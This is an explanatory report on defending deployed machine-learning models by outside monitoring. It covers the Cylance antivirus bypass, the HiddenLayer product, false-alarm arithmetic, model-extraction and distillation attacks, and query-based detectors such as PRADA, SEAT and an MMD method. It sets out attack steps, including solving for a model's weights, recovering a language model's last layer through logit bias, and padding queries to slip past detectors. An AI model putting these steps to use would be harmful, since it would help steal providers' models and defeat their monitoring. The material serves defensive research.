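# Protecting deployed AI models and their training data by monitoring them from outside

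## What is being protected, and what does non-invasive monitoring mean?

Non-invasive monitoring is a way of defending a machine-learning model without altering it or reading its internal calculations. The defender looks for signs of an attack in the model's inputs and outputs, in who is using it, and in how the machines that run it behave. Companies that sell access to models or build them into products use such monitoring against people who try to copy a model, fool it, extract its training data, or exploit material planted in that data.

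### The Cylance case

A failure at the antivirus maker Cylance, a BlackBerry company, led to one of the first commercial products of this kind. Cylance sold a program that used a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples) to judge whether a file was malicious. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber disclosed that it could get most malware past the network by appending text strings from a video game.

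Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers analyzed the model in a malware detector. On its most detailed setting, the product's log showed a score for each file, from -1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. The researchers then took the product apart on their own computer, found the model inside it, and wrote a small program that called the scoring function directly. The engine converted each file into about 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on whether particular strings occurred in the file, and used three matrix multiplications to reduce them to one score. A separate mechanism could override the score for files that closely resembled a few dozen listed exceptions, one of which was named after the online game Rocket League.

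The researchers guessed that Cylance had once misjudged the game and then retrained the model to favour files like it. So they bought the game, extracted the strings from its main program file and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Mimikatz's score went from -852 to 999. They later cut the added text to 60 kilobytes and tried it on 384 malicious files. With the text appended several times, 88.54% of the files passed as harmless and still ran as before.

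Other accounts give lower figures. SecurityWeek reports "over 83%", probably because it counts only files to which the researchers had added the text once. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a body that tracks software flaws, gives a rate of about 85% and also reports Cylance's internal figure of 50%. BlackBerry (2019) disputed the word "universal" and said the trick got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company made the file parser harder to tamper with, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks more laborious, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" gave an attacker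 enough to exploit.

Cylance shipped its model to customers, so the researchers could test any number of files without querying Cylance, and the company's server logs would not have shown the search. Monitoring might still have detected the result if files with the same 60 kilobytes of game text had started appearing on customers' machines, but by then the attacker would already have had a working method.

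### The parts of a deployed model

Most commercial models today run on the provider's own servers, and outsiders use them through an API, the interface that accepts queries and returns answers. This lets the provider observe the model's use in a way that Cylance could not. Examining such a system part by part is useful because attackers and defenders have different access at each point.

| Part | What an attacker can do there | What an outside monitor can see |
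|---|---|---|
| Training data, the examples from which the model learned | Plant material before training, or try to recover records afterwards through the model's answers | Only whatever effect the data has on answers |
| Weights, the numbers learned in training | Steal the file, or approximate it from answers | Nothing inside the file, though a theft may show in network traffic |
| API | Send chosen queries and study the answers | Each query and answer, with its time and account |
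| Document store that some models consult before answering | Plant a document for the model to find | The passages that the system fetches |
| Logs of past use | Spread queries over many accounts so that each record looks ordinary | Patterns across queries, days and accounts |
| Machines that run the model | Break in, or run hostile software alongside it | Power, memory and network use |

The weights need the most protection in one sense, since anyone who has them can run the model without the provider. But an attacker with only an ordinary account can do a surprising amount through the API, which is also where the defender can observe the most.

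Attacks on these parts differ first in what the attacker wants. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. An attacker who wants to fool the model looks for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, like the padded Mimikatz file. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which text in the input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Other attackers want to learn about the training data, either by getting the model to reproduce passages it memorised (training-data extraction) or by working out whether a particular record was in the data (membership inference). Data poisoning corrupts what the model learns from or consults, and can leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

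Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with black-box access can query the model and see its answers, but not its weights or internal computations. An attacker with white-box access can see those too. Skylight Cyber got white-box access from a product anyone could buy, because the package contained both the model and the key to decrypt it.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence, although researchers often treat the two as one. Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, define a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the model nor the defence, a white-box attacker as one who knows both, and a "semi-white box" attacker as one who knows either. A detector can do well against someone who has all the model's weights but doesn't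 know the detector exists, but this is little evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses the defence and changes behaviour to suit.

An attacker's access can also change during an attack. Adversarial examples often work on more than one network, as Sivamani and colleagues note, so an attacker who first copies a hosted model can then search the copy for weaknesses on their own machine, with the same kind of access Skylight Cyber had in 2019. The provider may be able to see the copying, but not the search that follows.

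### What counts as non-invasive

In this report, monitoring is non-invasive if it does not change the model or read its internal state. It can use inputs, outputs, account data and measurements of the machines running the model.

The first condition rules out adversarial training, probably the best-known defence against adversarial examples, because it changes the model's weights. The developer generates altered inputs, labels them correctly and trains the model on them so that it learns to resist similar alterations. The model tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, a trade-off that Sivamani and colleagues describe as well documented, and the developer has to train it further to cover new attacks. Anyone who runs a model bought from someone else may not be able to use this defence at all.

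The second condition rules out detectors that leave a model's weights unchanged but read its intermediate results (activations). This excludes the observer networks of Sivamani and colleagues, who call them "non-intrusive". An alteration too small to see in an image tends to grow as it passes through a network's layers, until it looks like heavy noise. The researchers therefore froze an 18-layer image classifier and attached four small detector networks at different depths. Each detector read the classifier's activations and voted on whether the image was clean or adversarial, and two adversarial votes were enough to raise an alarm.

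On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the four together caught 99.5% of images altered by a simple one-step attack and 89.1% of those altered by the attack they detected least often. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, detection rates ranged from 85.0% to 97.5%. The four wrongly flagged at most 12 in 10,000 clean images.

These are good numbers for an easy version of the problem. The researchers trained the detectors on the same kind of attack that they then tested, left unfamiliar attacks to future work, and assumed an attacker who knew the classifier completely but not the detectors. They used "non-intrusive" to mean that the original network kept its weights, so a developer could plug the detectors into an existing model. But their method needs access to the hidden layers, which a customer who only rents a model through an API cannot see.

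Whether a detector is non-invasive affects who can use it. *PromptShield* (2025) makes the same distinction as this reference. Its prompt-injection detector works without the model's internals, while an earlier detector, Attention Tracker, needs the model's attention scores (internal numbers that record how strongly each part of a text bears on the others). Providers of closed models might not release those scores, so in practice only the provider could run Attention Tracker on such a model.

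### HiddenLayer's product and its claims

Three former Cylance employees, Christopher Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, launched HiddenLayer on 19 July 2022, three years after the Skylight disclosure. Sestito told reporters that the three had led the repair work. In Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022), he says that the attackers had gone through the product itself and "interacted with the model enough" to find where it was weakest. That is fair, but the interaction took place on the Skylight researchers' own computer, so a provider watching its own API would have missed the episode that inspired HiddenLayer's product.

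The launch text, carried in DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* (2022), calls the product "non-invasive" and claims that it detects attacks without access to, or prior knowledge of, the customer's model or training data. Avendano (2022), in *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, a post on the company's own site, explains the mechanism. A model first turns any input, whether an image or a bank transaction, into a list of numbers called a vector. The customer wraps a small piece of HiddenLayer software around the model, and for each query that software sends the vector and the model's prediction to HiddenLayer's servers. There a mixture of hand-written rules and machine learning looks for abnormal traffic, and the customer gets an alert. (HiddenLayer also presents the use of vectors as a protection for users' privacy, a claim that belongs with the costs to users.)

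This is non-invasive by the two conditions above, although the product still needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. It works without the model's weights, but the vectors exist only inside the customer's system, after the input arrives and before the model processes it.

As evidence that the monitoring works, Avendano describes four in-house trials with public attack tools. In one, a program called MalwareRL repeatedly modified and resubmitted a malicious file until an antivirus model scored it as harmless, and HiddenLayer's monitor produced "a flurry of alerts". The other three involved an image classifier, a fraud detector and an attempt to copy a model. For these, the post describes signs that could reveal the attack, such as long runs of nearly identical inputs from one requester, but it reports no detection rate. It does not report on false alarms in any of the four trials.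 An undated HiddenLayer data sheet lists a wider range of attacks that the product is said to cover, including data poisoning, but also gives no measurements.

The product still observes models from outside, but it is no longer limited to anonymous numbers. In March, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that customers could reconstruct every session of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with a model's help. A June release from HiddenLayer (2026) lists prompts, responses, agent actions and tool use among the things it monitors. The lack of published results does not seem to have deterred investors. The company had raised $6 million by October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022), and Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports a further $100 million in September 2026.

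There appears to be no published independent test of HiddenLayer's product. In March 2026 the testing laboratory SecureIQLab announced in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) that sellers across this market had until then based their claims on their own tests. It planned to publish results in August, but none appear to be available. NSS Labs, another laboratory, also has a test framework but no visible results. Even a good score in SecureIQLab's test would leave much of the 2022 promise untested, because the attack scenarios in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) cover prompts, leaked data, harmful answers and poisoned documents, but not whether a product detects someone copying a model.

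### Why most alarms can be false

Evaluating a claim to "detect attacks" requires both the true positive rate (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that raise one). One rate is not enough, because a detector can achieve a perfect true positive rate by flagging everything or a false positive rate of zero by flagging nothing.

Real products come close to both extremes. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven prompt-injection guards on legal contracts containing hidden hostile instructions. Some guards flagged nearly every document, and others flagged almost none. One had no false positives, but only because it was so reluctant to flag anything. It tended to rate a contract as less suspicious after the hostile text was added than before.

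When attackers are rare, a detector that catches most of them and has a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector flags 90% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the others. It flags 90 attackers' accounts and about 1,000 other accounts, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that belong to attackers (the base rate), then:

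share of alarms that are right = (true positive rate × *p*) ÷ (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching more attackers hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 47%. A false positive rate that looks tiny in a research paper may therefore still produce many false alarms in use. The observer networks' worst false positive rate, 0.12%, would mean about 1,200 false alarms per million harmless inputs.

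The example assumes one verdict per account. If the 0.1% false-alarm rate applied to each query instead, and errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 queries would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the provider does with an alarm. A flagged account is more than 800 times as likely to belong to an attacker as a randomly chosen account, which has a 0.01% chance, and a list of 1,090 accounts is short enough for people to investigate. Closing them all would cut off about eleven honest customers for each attacker. A second check that caught 90% of the attackers on the list and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest accounts would reduce it to 81 attackers and about 10 honest customers. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. They may well not, because both are likely to flag a customer whose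 usage is unusual but innocent.

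## How can a model be copied through its own interface?

An attacker can copy some models exactly with a few dozen queries and a little algebra. Large neural networks are too complicated for that, so people who want to copy one usually train an imitation on its answers. In 2024, researchers found a way to recover the last layer of some commercial language models, though not the layers beneath it.

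### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is a simple and widely used method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A logistic regression with *d* inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Reversing the conversion gives a linear equation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

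Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*x* is the sum of each weight times its input, and log is the natural logarithm. The attacker chose *x* and got *p* back from the API, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and *b*. Each query gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three queries:

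| Input | Probability returned | log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | *b* = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.50 |

The top row gives *b* directly, and subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2.00 and −1.00. (With probabilities rounded to three decimals, the second weight really comes out at −0.996. More decimals would bring it closer.)

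In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained logistic regressions on public data and then copied them by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on the amount of training data, so copying a model can be cheap even if training it was expensive.

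The researchers also copied models that they had trained and hosted in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine-learning service. Copying two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and neither took more than two and a half minutes. The attacker can choose all these queries in advance, at random, and send them in one batch, which leaves few signs for a detector to find.

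BigML's models were decision trees, which have no equation to solve. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input and ends at a "leaf" with a label and a confidence value. The confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so it can identify the path the input took. The researchers found where the tree split by changing one feature of the input at a time and watching for a new confidence value. Copying the two trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

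As a precaution, an interface can return the label without the confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model well enough to match the original on over 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Imitating a large network

Equation-solving still works on very small neural networks, but less exactly, because the equations are not linear and a solver can stop at parameters that only nearly fit. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 unknown parameters. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96%.

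*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a more direct method for copying networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged when it is positive. So as an attacker varies the network's input along a line, the slope of the output stays constant until a unit switches on or off. From the change in slope at that point, the attacker can work out the unit's weights except for their sign, which takes a further step to determine.

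The method needs raw scores at 64-bit precision, and it doesn't extend to commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give four reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*: these models take words as inputs, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount; they contain many components besides ReLU units; they are far larger; and their APIs return rounded numbers. Even in a ReLU network, nobody can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all those out of it leaves every answer the same.

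The copier therefore tries to reproduce the model's behaviour rather than its weights. They choose queries, collect the original's answers and train a "student" model to give the same ones. Early answers can guide the choice of later queries, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The student can have a different design from the original, although a matching design can make the copy closer, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024).

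How well this works depends a lot on what data the copier already has. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had the photographs from ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 categories, but labeled them by querying the classifier instead of using ImageNet's labels. After about 130,000 queries, a copy trained on the classifier's answers had the right category among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels for those photographs reached 83.5%, so the classifier's labels were only slightly better. With 1.3 million queries, the copy reached 94.3%, compared with 97.2% for the original.

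In an easier test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker had the original model's training images without their labels. The original was 95.75% accurate. The student reached 88.0% with only 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000. This accuracy depended on a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, since ordinary training on 250 answers gave about 53%. Few real attackers would have the original's training images, but many might have a large set of similar ones.

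### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a copy is good enough depends on what the copier wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures:

- accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the *correct* answer;
- fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the *same answer as the original*, including its errors.

If the original model mistakes a husky for a wolf, an accurate copy answers "husky" and a faithful one answers "wolf". Someone who wants to sell a rival service cares about accuracy and would prefer not to copy the original's mistakes. An attacker who plans to search the copy for adversarial examples needs fidelity, because an input that fools the copy is useless to them unless it also fools the original.

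Fidelity is harder to get. In an experiment on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues trained multiple copies on the same answers from the original, varying only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random inputs. Wherever two copies disagree, at least one must differ from the original. Holding the random elements constant raised agreement on ordinary images only slightly, to 93.7%.

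Even the 93% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Test accuracy in this experiment was about 90%, and two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images must agree on at least 80% of them.

A rough copy can still be useful to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries, a tenth of the number of unknowns in the model, and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

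### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Most of the network's work goes into condensing the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *g*. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* with one row per token:

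*z* = *W g*

The list of scores *z* is much longer than the hidden vector. For example, LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the version. Carlini and colleagues built their attack on this difference in length.

Suppose a toy model's hidden vector has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its vocabulary has three tokens with scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. One prompt might produce the scores (1, 0, 1) and another (0, 1, 1). A third might produce (3, 2, 5), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every later list will also be a mixture of the first two, so an outsider can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers without seeing it.

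With a real model, the attacker collects more than *h* full lists of scores and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the first *h* directions. Counting the directions before the drop gave 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden size is 2,048, and the correct figure, 8,192, for the largest LLaMA.

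The same lists of scores also reveal *W*, up to a transformation. If someone multiplied *W* by an invertible *h* × *h* matrix *G* and changed the rest of the network to produce *G*⁻¹*g* instead of *g*, every score would stay the same, because *WG* · *G*⁻¹*g* = *Wg*, so queries can't tell these versions apart. Most modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how this narrows the possibilities to rotations of one matrix, which scores alone can't distinguish.

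Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a "logit bias" to the score of any token, which is useful for banning a word or forcing a choice between a few options. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. They then subtracted the bias and compared the four with that token to get their original scores relative to it. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the whole list.

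With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models as they stood in January 2024:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

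OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Despite the low prices, the attack can involve a lot of traffic. Carlini and colleagues give an upper limit of 20 million queries for recovering ada's last layer.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a size for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers could only raise the measurement. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

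A copier gains little from the last layer alone. In the smallest LLaMA, that layer holds about 131 million of the model's 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. The attack also can't extract the layers below it, because they are not linear. Khilar argues that much of what those layers contain has no effect on the model's answers. In a tiny toy network, he could change 87.5% of the weights in one matrix of the layer below without altering any output, because the inputs never used them. He has not proved this for realistic models.

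Google limited queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities, and OpenAI then did the same on 3 March 2024. According to the researchers' web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), these limits make the attack more expensive but not impossible. The researchers had also worked out a version that needs no log-probabilities, at roughly ten times the cost. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack. A customer reports in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that since 3 March the bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned.

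OpenAI still documents the logit bias setting. But in a more recent forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The attack on those five models is therefore best treated as a past result. It showed that one convenient API setting can expose part of a model that its owner thought was secret.

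### Distilling a language model

None of those changes stops distillation, which needs only the text that the model writes. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and outsiders can use the same technique without permission. The researchers behind the last-layer attack wrote in 2024 that stealing or distilling a model generally wasn't more cost-effective than training one. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), however, describes distillation as a well-known way for companies to catch up with a competitor at drastically lower cost.

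The copier sends prompts to the "teacher" model and saves its answers, then takes an existing model as the student and trains it further on the saved pairs. At each token of a saved answer, the student sees the prompt and the teacher's text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(teacher's next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

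If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds 0.22. Copiers can also use the saved answers in reinforcement learning, where the student generates its own attempts and a score derived from the teacher's answers rewards the better ones.

Diao and colleagues distinguish copying one skill, such as mathematics or programming, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying general ability takes far more queries, because the prompts have to cover so many subjects. A copier who can make only a limited number of queries does better to use them on one valuable skill. More answers help, but with diminishing returns. In the theory that Diao and colleagues use, the bound on how much worse the copy does on new prompts than on its training data is inversely proportional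 to the square root of the number of independent answers, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers.

Many current models can write out their working before they answer, and this working is more useful to a copier than the answer alone. For 17 × 24, the bare answer, 408, gives the student one short string to match, which it could memorize. A written solution (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) also shows how to split the problem up, and the same split works for other numbers. A solution of 500 tokens gives the student 500 predictions to correct, while a bare answer might give it two or three. The working is useful to the copier as long as learning to write it helps the student get more answers right, even if it isn't a true account of how the teacher reached its answer.

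Small models show the same pattern, since copying them took far fewer queries when the service returned confidence values as well as labels. This result doesn't measure how much a language model's reasoning steps help a copier, which probably varies with the task and the model being trained. But copiers seem to value them. Diao and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that large campaigns, each spread over many accounts, targeted reasoning, tool use and coding in particular.

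Comparing a distilled language model with its teacher is harder than comparing two image classifiers, whose labels either match or don't. Two good answers to a question can differ in every sentence, so researchers tend to score the student on a standard test. Diao and colleagues, for example, used a teacher with 397 billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and students with 7 or 8 billion, and tested the students on mathematics and programming problems. Such tests measure accuracy, so a student could equal its teacher's score while getting different problems wrong. A mathematics score also doesn't measure how well the student handles contracts or French.

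The student also learns only what the copier's prompts drew out of the teacher. If the prompts were all about programming, the student's answers on other subjects will mostly resemble those it gave before distillation. The classifier experiments suggest that the two models are likely to agree least on unusual inputs, though the percentages come from small image models and shouldn't be carried over to language models. The student also misses any changes made to the teacher after the copier stops collecting answers, so a copier who wants to keep up with an improving teacher has to query it again.

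## Can copying be detected from the queries alone?

A provider can sometimes detect copying from the queries alone, but only by examining many queries together, and only if enough of them come from the copier. In a 2026 test on text, a detector flagged every batch of 1,500 queries that came entirely from a copier. When only one query in twenty came from the copier, the detector flagged 59% of the batches. The test used batches assembled from public datasets, and copying is harder to detect in real traffic for several reasons.

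### Why single queries look harmless

Someone trying to copy a model wants answers to the kind of question it is good at, and so do its customers. For example, a nurse and a program collecting training data could send a medical model the same question about the usual dose of an antibiotic.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) shows how little a single query reveals about whether it is part of an attack. Two existing detectors of unusual text scored queries from published extraction attacks one at a time. Each detector's result is the chance that it rates a random attack query as more unusual than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. DATE, a neural network trained to spot odd text, scored 49.5%. The other detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a query lies from the centre of the harmless queries, allowing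 for their spread. It scored 70.1%, although it had scored above 97% on the task its designers used to test it.

Single queries can be more revealing when the copier has no realistic data and has to invent inputs. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector for this case, built to protect models that detect intrusions in energy systems. It compares each query with a statistical model of normal inputs and ignores who sent it, so spreading the queries over 100 accounts doesn't help the copier. But the detector works only if the copier's inputs look abnormal. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is becoming less reliable, partly because developers now train models on such varied data. For a general-purpose chatbot, almost any sensible text is a normal input.

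The alternative is to look for a pattern across many queries.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed one of the first general detectors of this kind. They assumed a copier who starts with only a few real images, sends them to the model, and trains a rough student model on the answers. The copier then makes new queries by altering the old ones in directions calculated from the student. The alterations have a fixed size, so many new queries lie at nearly the same distance from an old one. The researchers expected ordinary customers' queries to lack this regularity, with the distances between them roughly following a normal distribution (a bell curve).

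PRADA checks each client separately. When a query arrives, it finds the nearest earlier query to which the model gave the same label and records the distance between them. For images, this is the straight-line distance between their pixel values. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, PRADA discards the extreme ones and runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of how well numbers fit a bell curve. The test produces a value between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit, and PRADA raises an alarm if the value is below a threshold.

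PRADA detected two attacks on a model that recognizes handwritten digits after 120 to 140 queries, soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones. A third attack, which began with random inputs, took 5,560 queries to detect. None of the simulated harmless clients set off an alarm.

PRADA worked less well on a model that recognises road signs. With a threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms, it missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but set off many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of the same sign as it approached, because such pictures are naturally similar. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

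PRADA misses some kinds of copying. Someone copying a logistic regression can finish before PRADA makes its first test. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is also insensitive to copiers who send ordinary photographs from another public collection, because such photographs have no artificial spacing. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier in a similar way.

A copier who knows how PRADA works can also add dummy queries until the distances fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. They regard this as a lower limit because they calculated which distances the copier would need without producing queries at those distances. The extra queries would raise the copier's bill but wouldn't prevent copying.

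### SEAT and pairs of similar queries

SEAT, a later detector for image models, counts pairs. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), in *SEAT*, trained a network to produce an embedding for each image, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. SEAT then looks for accounts with too many pairs of unusually similar images. An account with 100 queries has 4,950 pairs, so even a modest habit of reusing old images can stand out. (The same idea underlies checks for people searching for adversarial examples, who also send long runs of near-identical inputs.)

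In Liu and colleagues' summary of the original results, fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts triggered false alarms across 13 sets of images. Copiers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

Neither method distinguished copiers from harmless users well when Liu and colleagues applied it to text in its original form. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of harmless query streams and 49.0% of copiers' streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless accounts and 15.0% of copiers' accounts. This makes sense because people who copy language models usually take prompts from existing text or write new ones, rather than making tiny numerical changes to old ones, so the regular spacing that PRADA looks for may be absent.

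### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues compare the overall mix of incoming queries with the usual mix. They apply this to a "window" of traffic, which can be a batch of queries from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect past queries believed to be harmless, and turn each into an embedding with a small, freely available language model.
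2. Draw two random batches from this reference pool and calculate how different they are. Repeat this 1,000 times to find out how much harmless batches differ by chance.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those 1,000 scores.
4. When a new window arrives, compare it with 20 random batches of the same size from the pool, and average the 20 scores.
5. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

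The provider needs no examples of attacks for any of this, which helps because it may not know what the next copier's queries will look like.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same source. For a reference batch *X* of *m* queries and an incoming window *Y* of *n* queries, the estimate of its square is:

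MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The kernel *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity between different queries in the reference batch, and the second is the same average for the incoming window. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and an incoming one. If both batches come from the same source, queries are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the terms nearly cancel. If the sources differ, queries are less similar across the batches, and the result is positive.

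The kernel also needs a scale that determines how close two queries must be to count as similar. Liu and colleagues took it from the median distance between harmless queries, then averaged the kernel over half, one, two and four times that scale to make the result less sensitive to the choice of scale.

For example, suppose half of the queries a service's customers send are about cooking and half are about travel. Let *k* be 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise. The reference batch has two queries on each topic. Two of its six pairs are on the same topic, so the first term is 0.33.

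| Incoming window | Average similarity within it | Average similarity across batches | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cooking, 2 travel | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 + 0.33 − 1.00 = −0.33 |
| 3 cooking, 1 travel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 + 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.17 |
| 4 cooking | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 + 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.33 |

(The estimate can be negative because the first two terms leave out each query's comparison with itself. This matters a lot with four queries and very little with 1,500.)

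A copier who wanted only the model's knowledge of cooking would produce the last row. But four harmless queries would all be about one topic by chance one time in eight and get the same score, so no threshold can separate the two cases. With 100 queries per window, an evenly mixed window would score −0.01 and an all-cooking window 0.49, and harmless customers would practically never produce an all-cooking window by accident.

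### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

To test the method, Liu and colleagues paired copiers' queries from four published attacks with harmless queries from public datasets:

| Attack | Copier's queries | Harmless queries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Generated medical questions | Medical questions from logs of ChatGPT conversations | 1 |
| Model Leeching | Questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, wrapped in a template | The same dataset's questions without the template | 1 |
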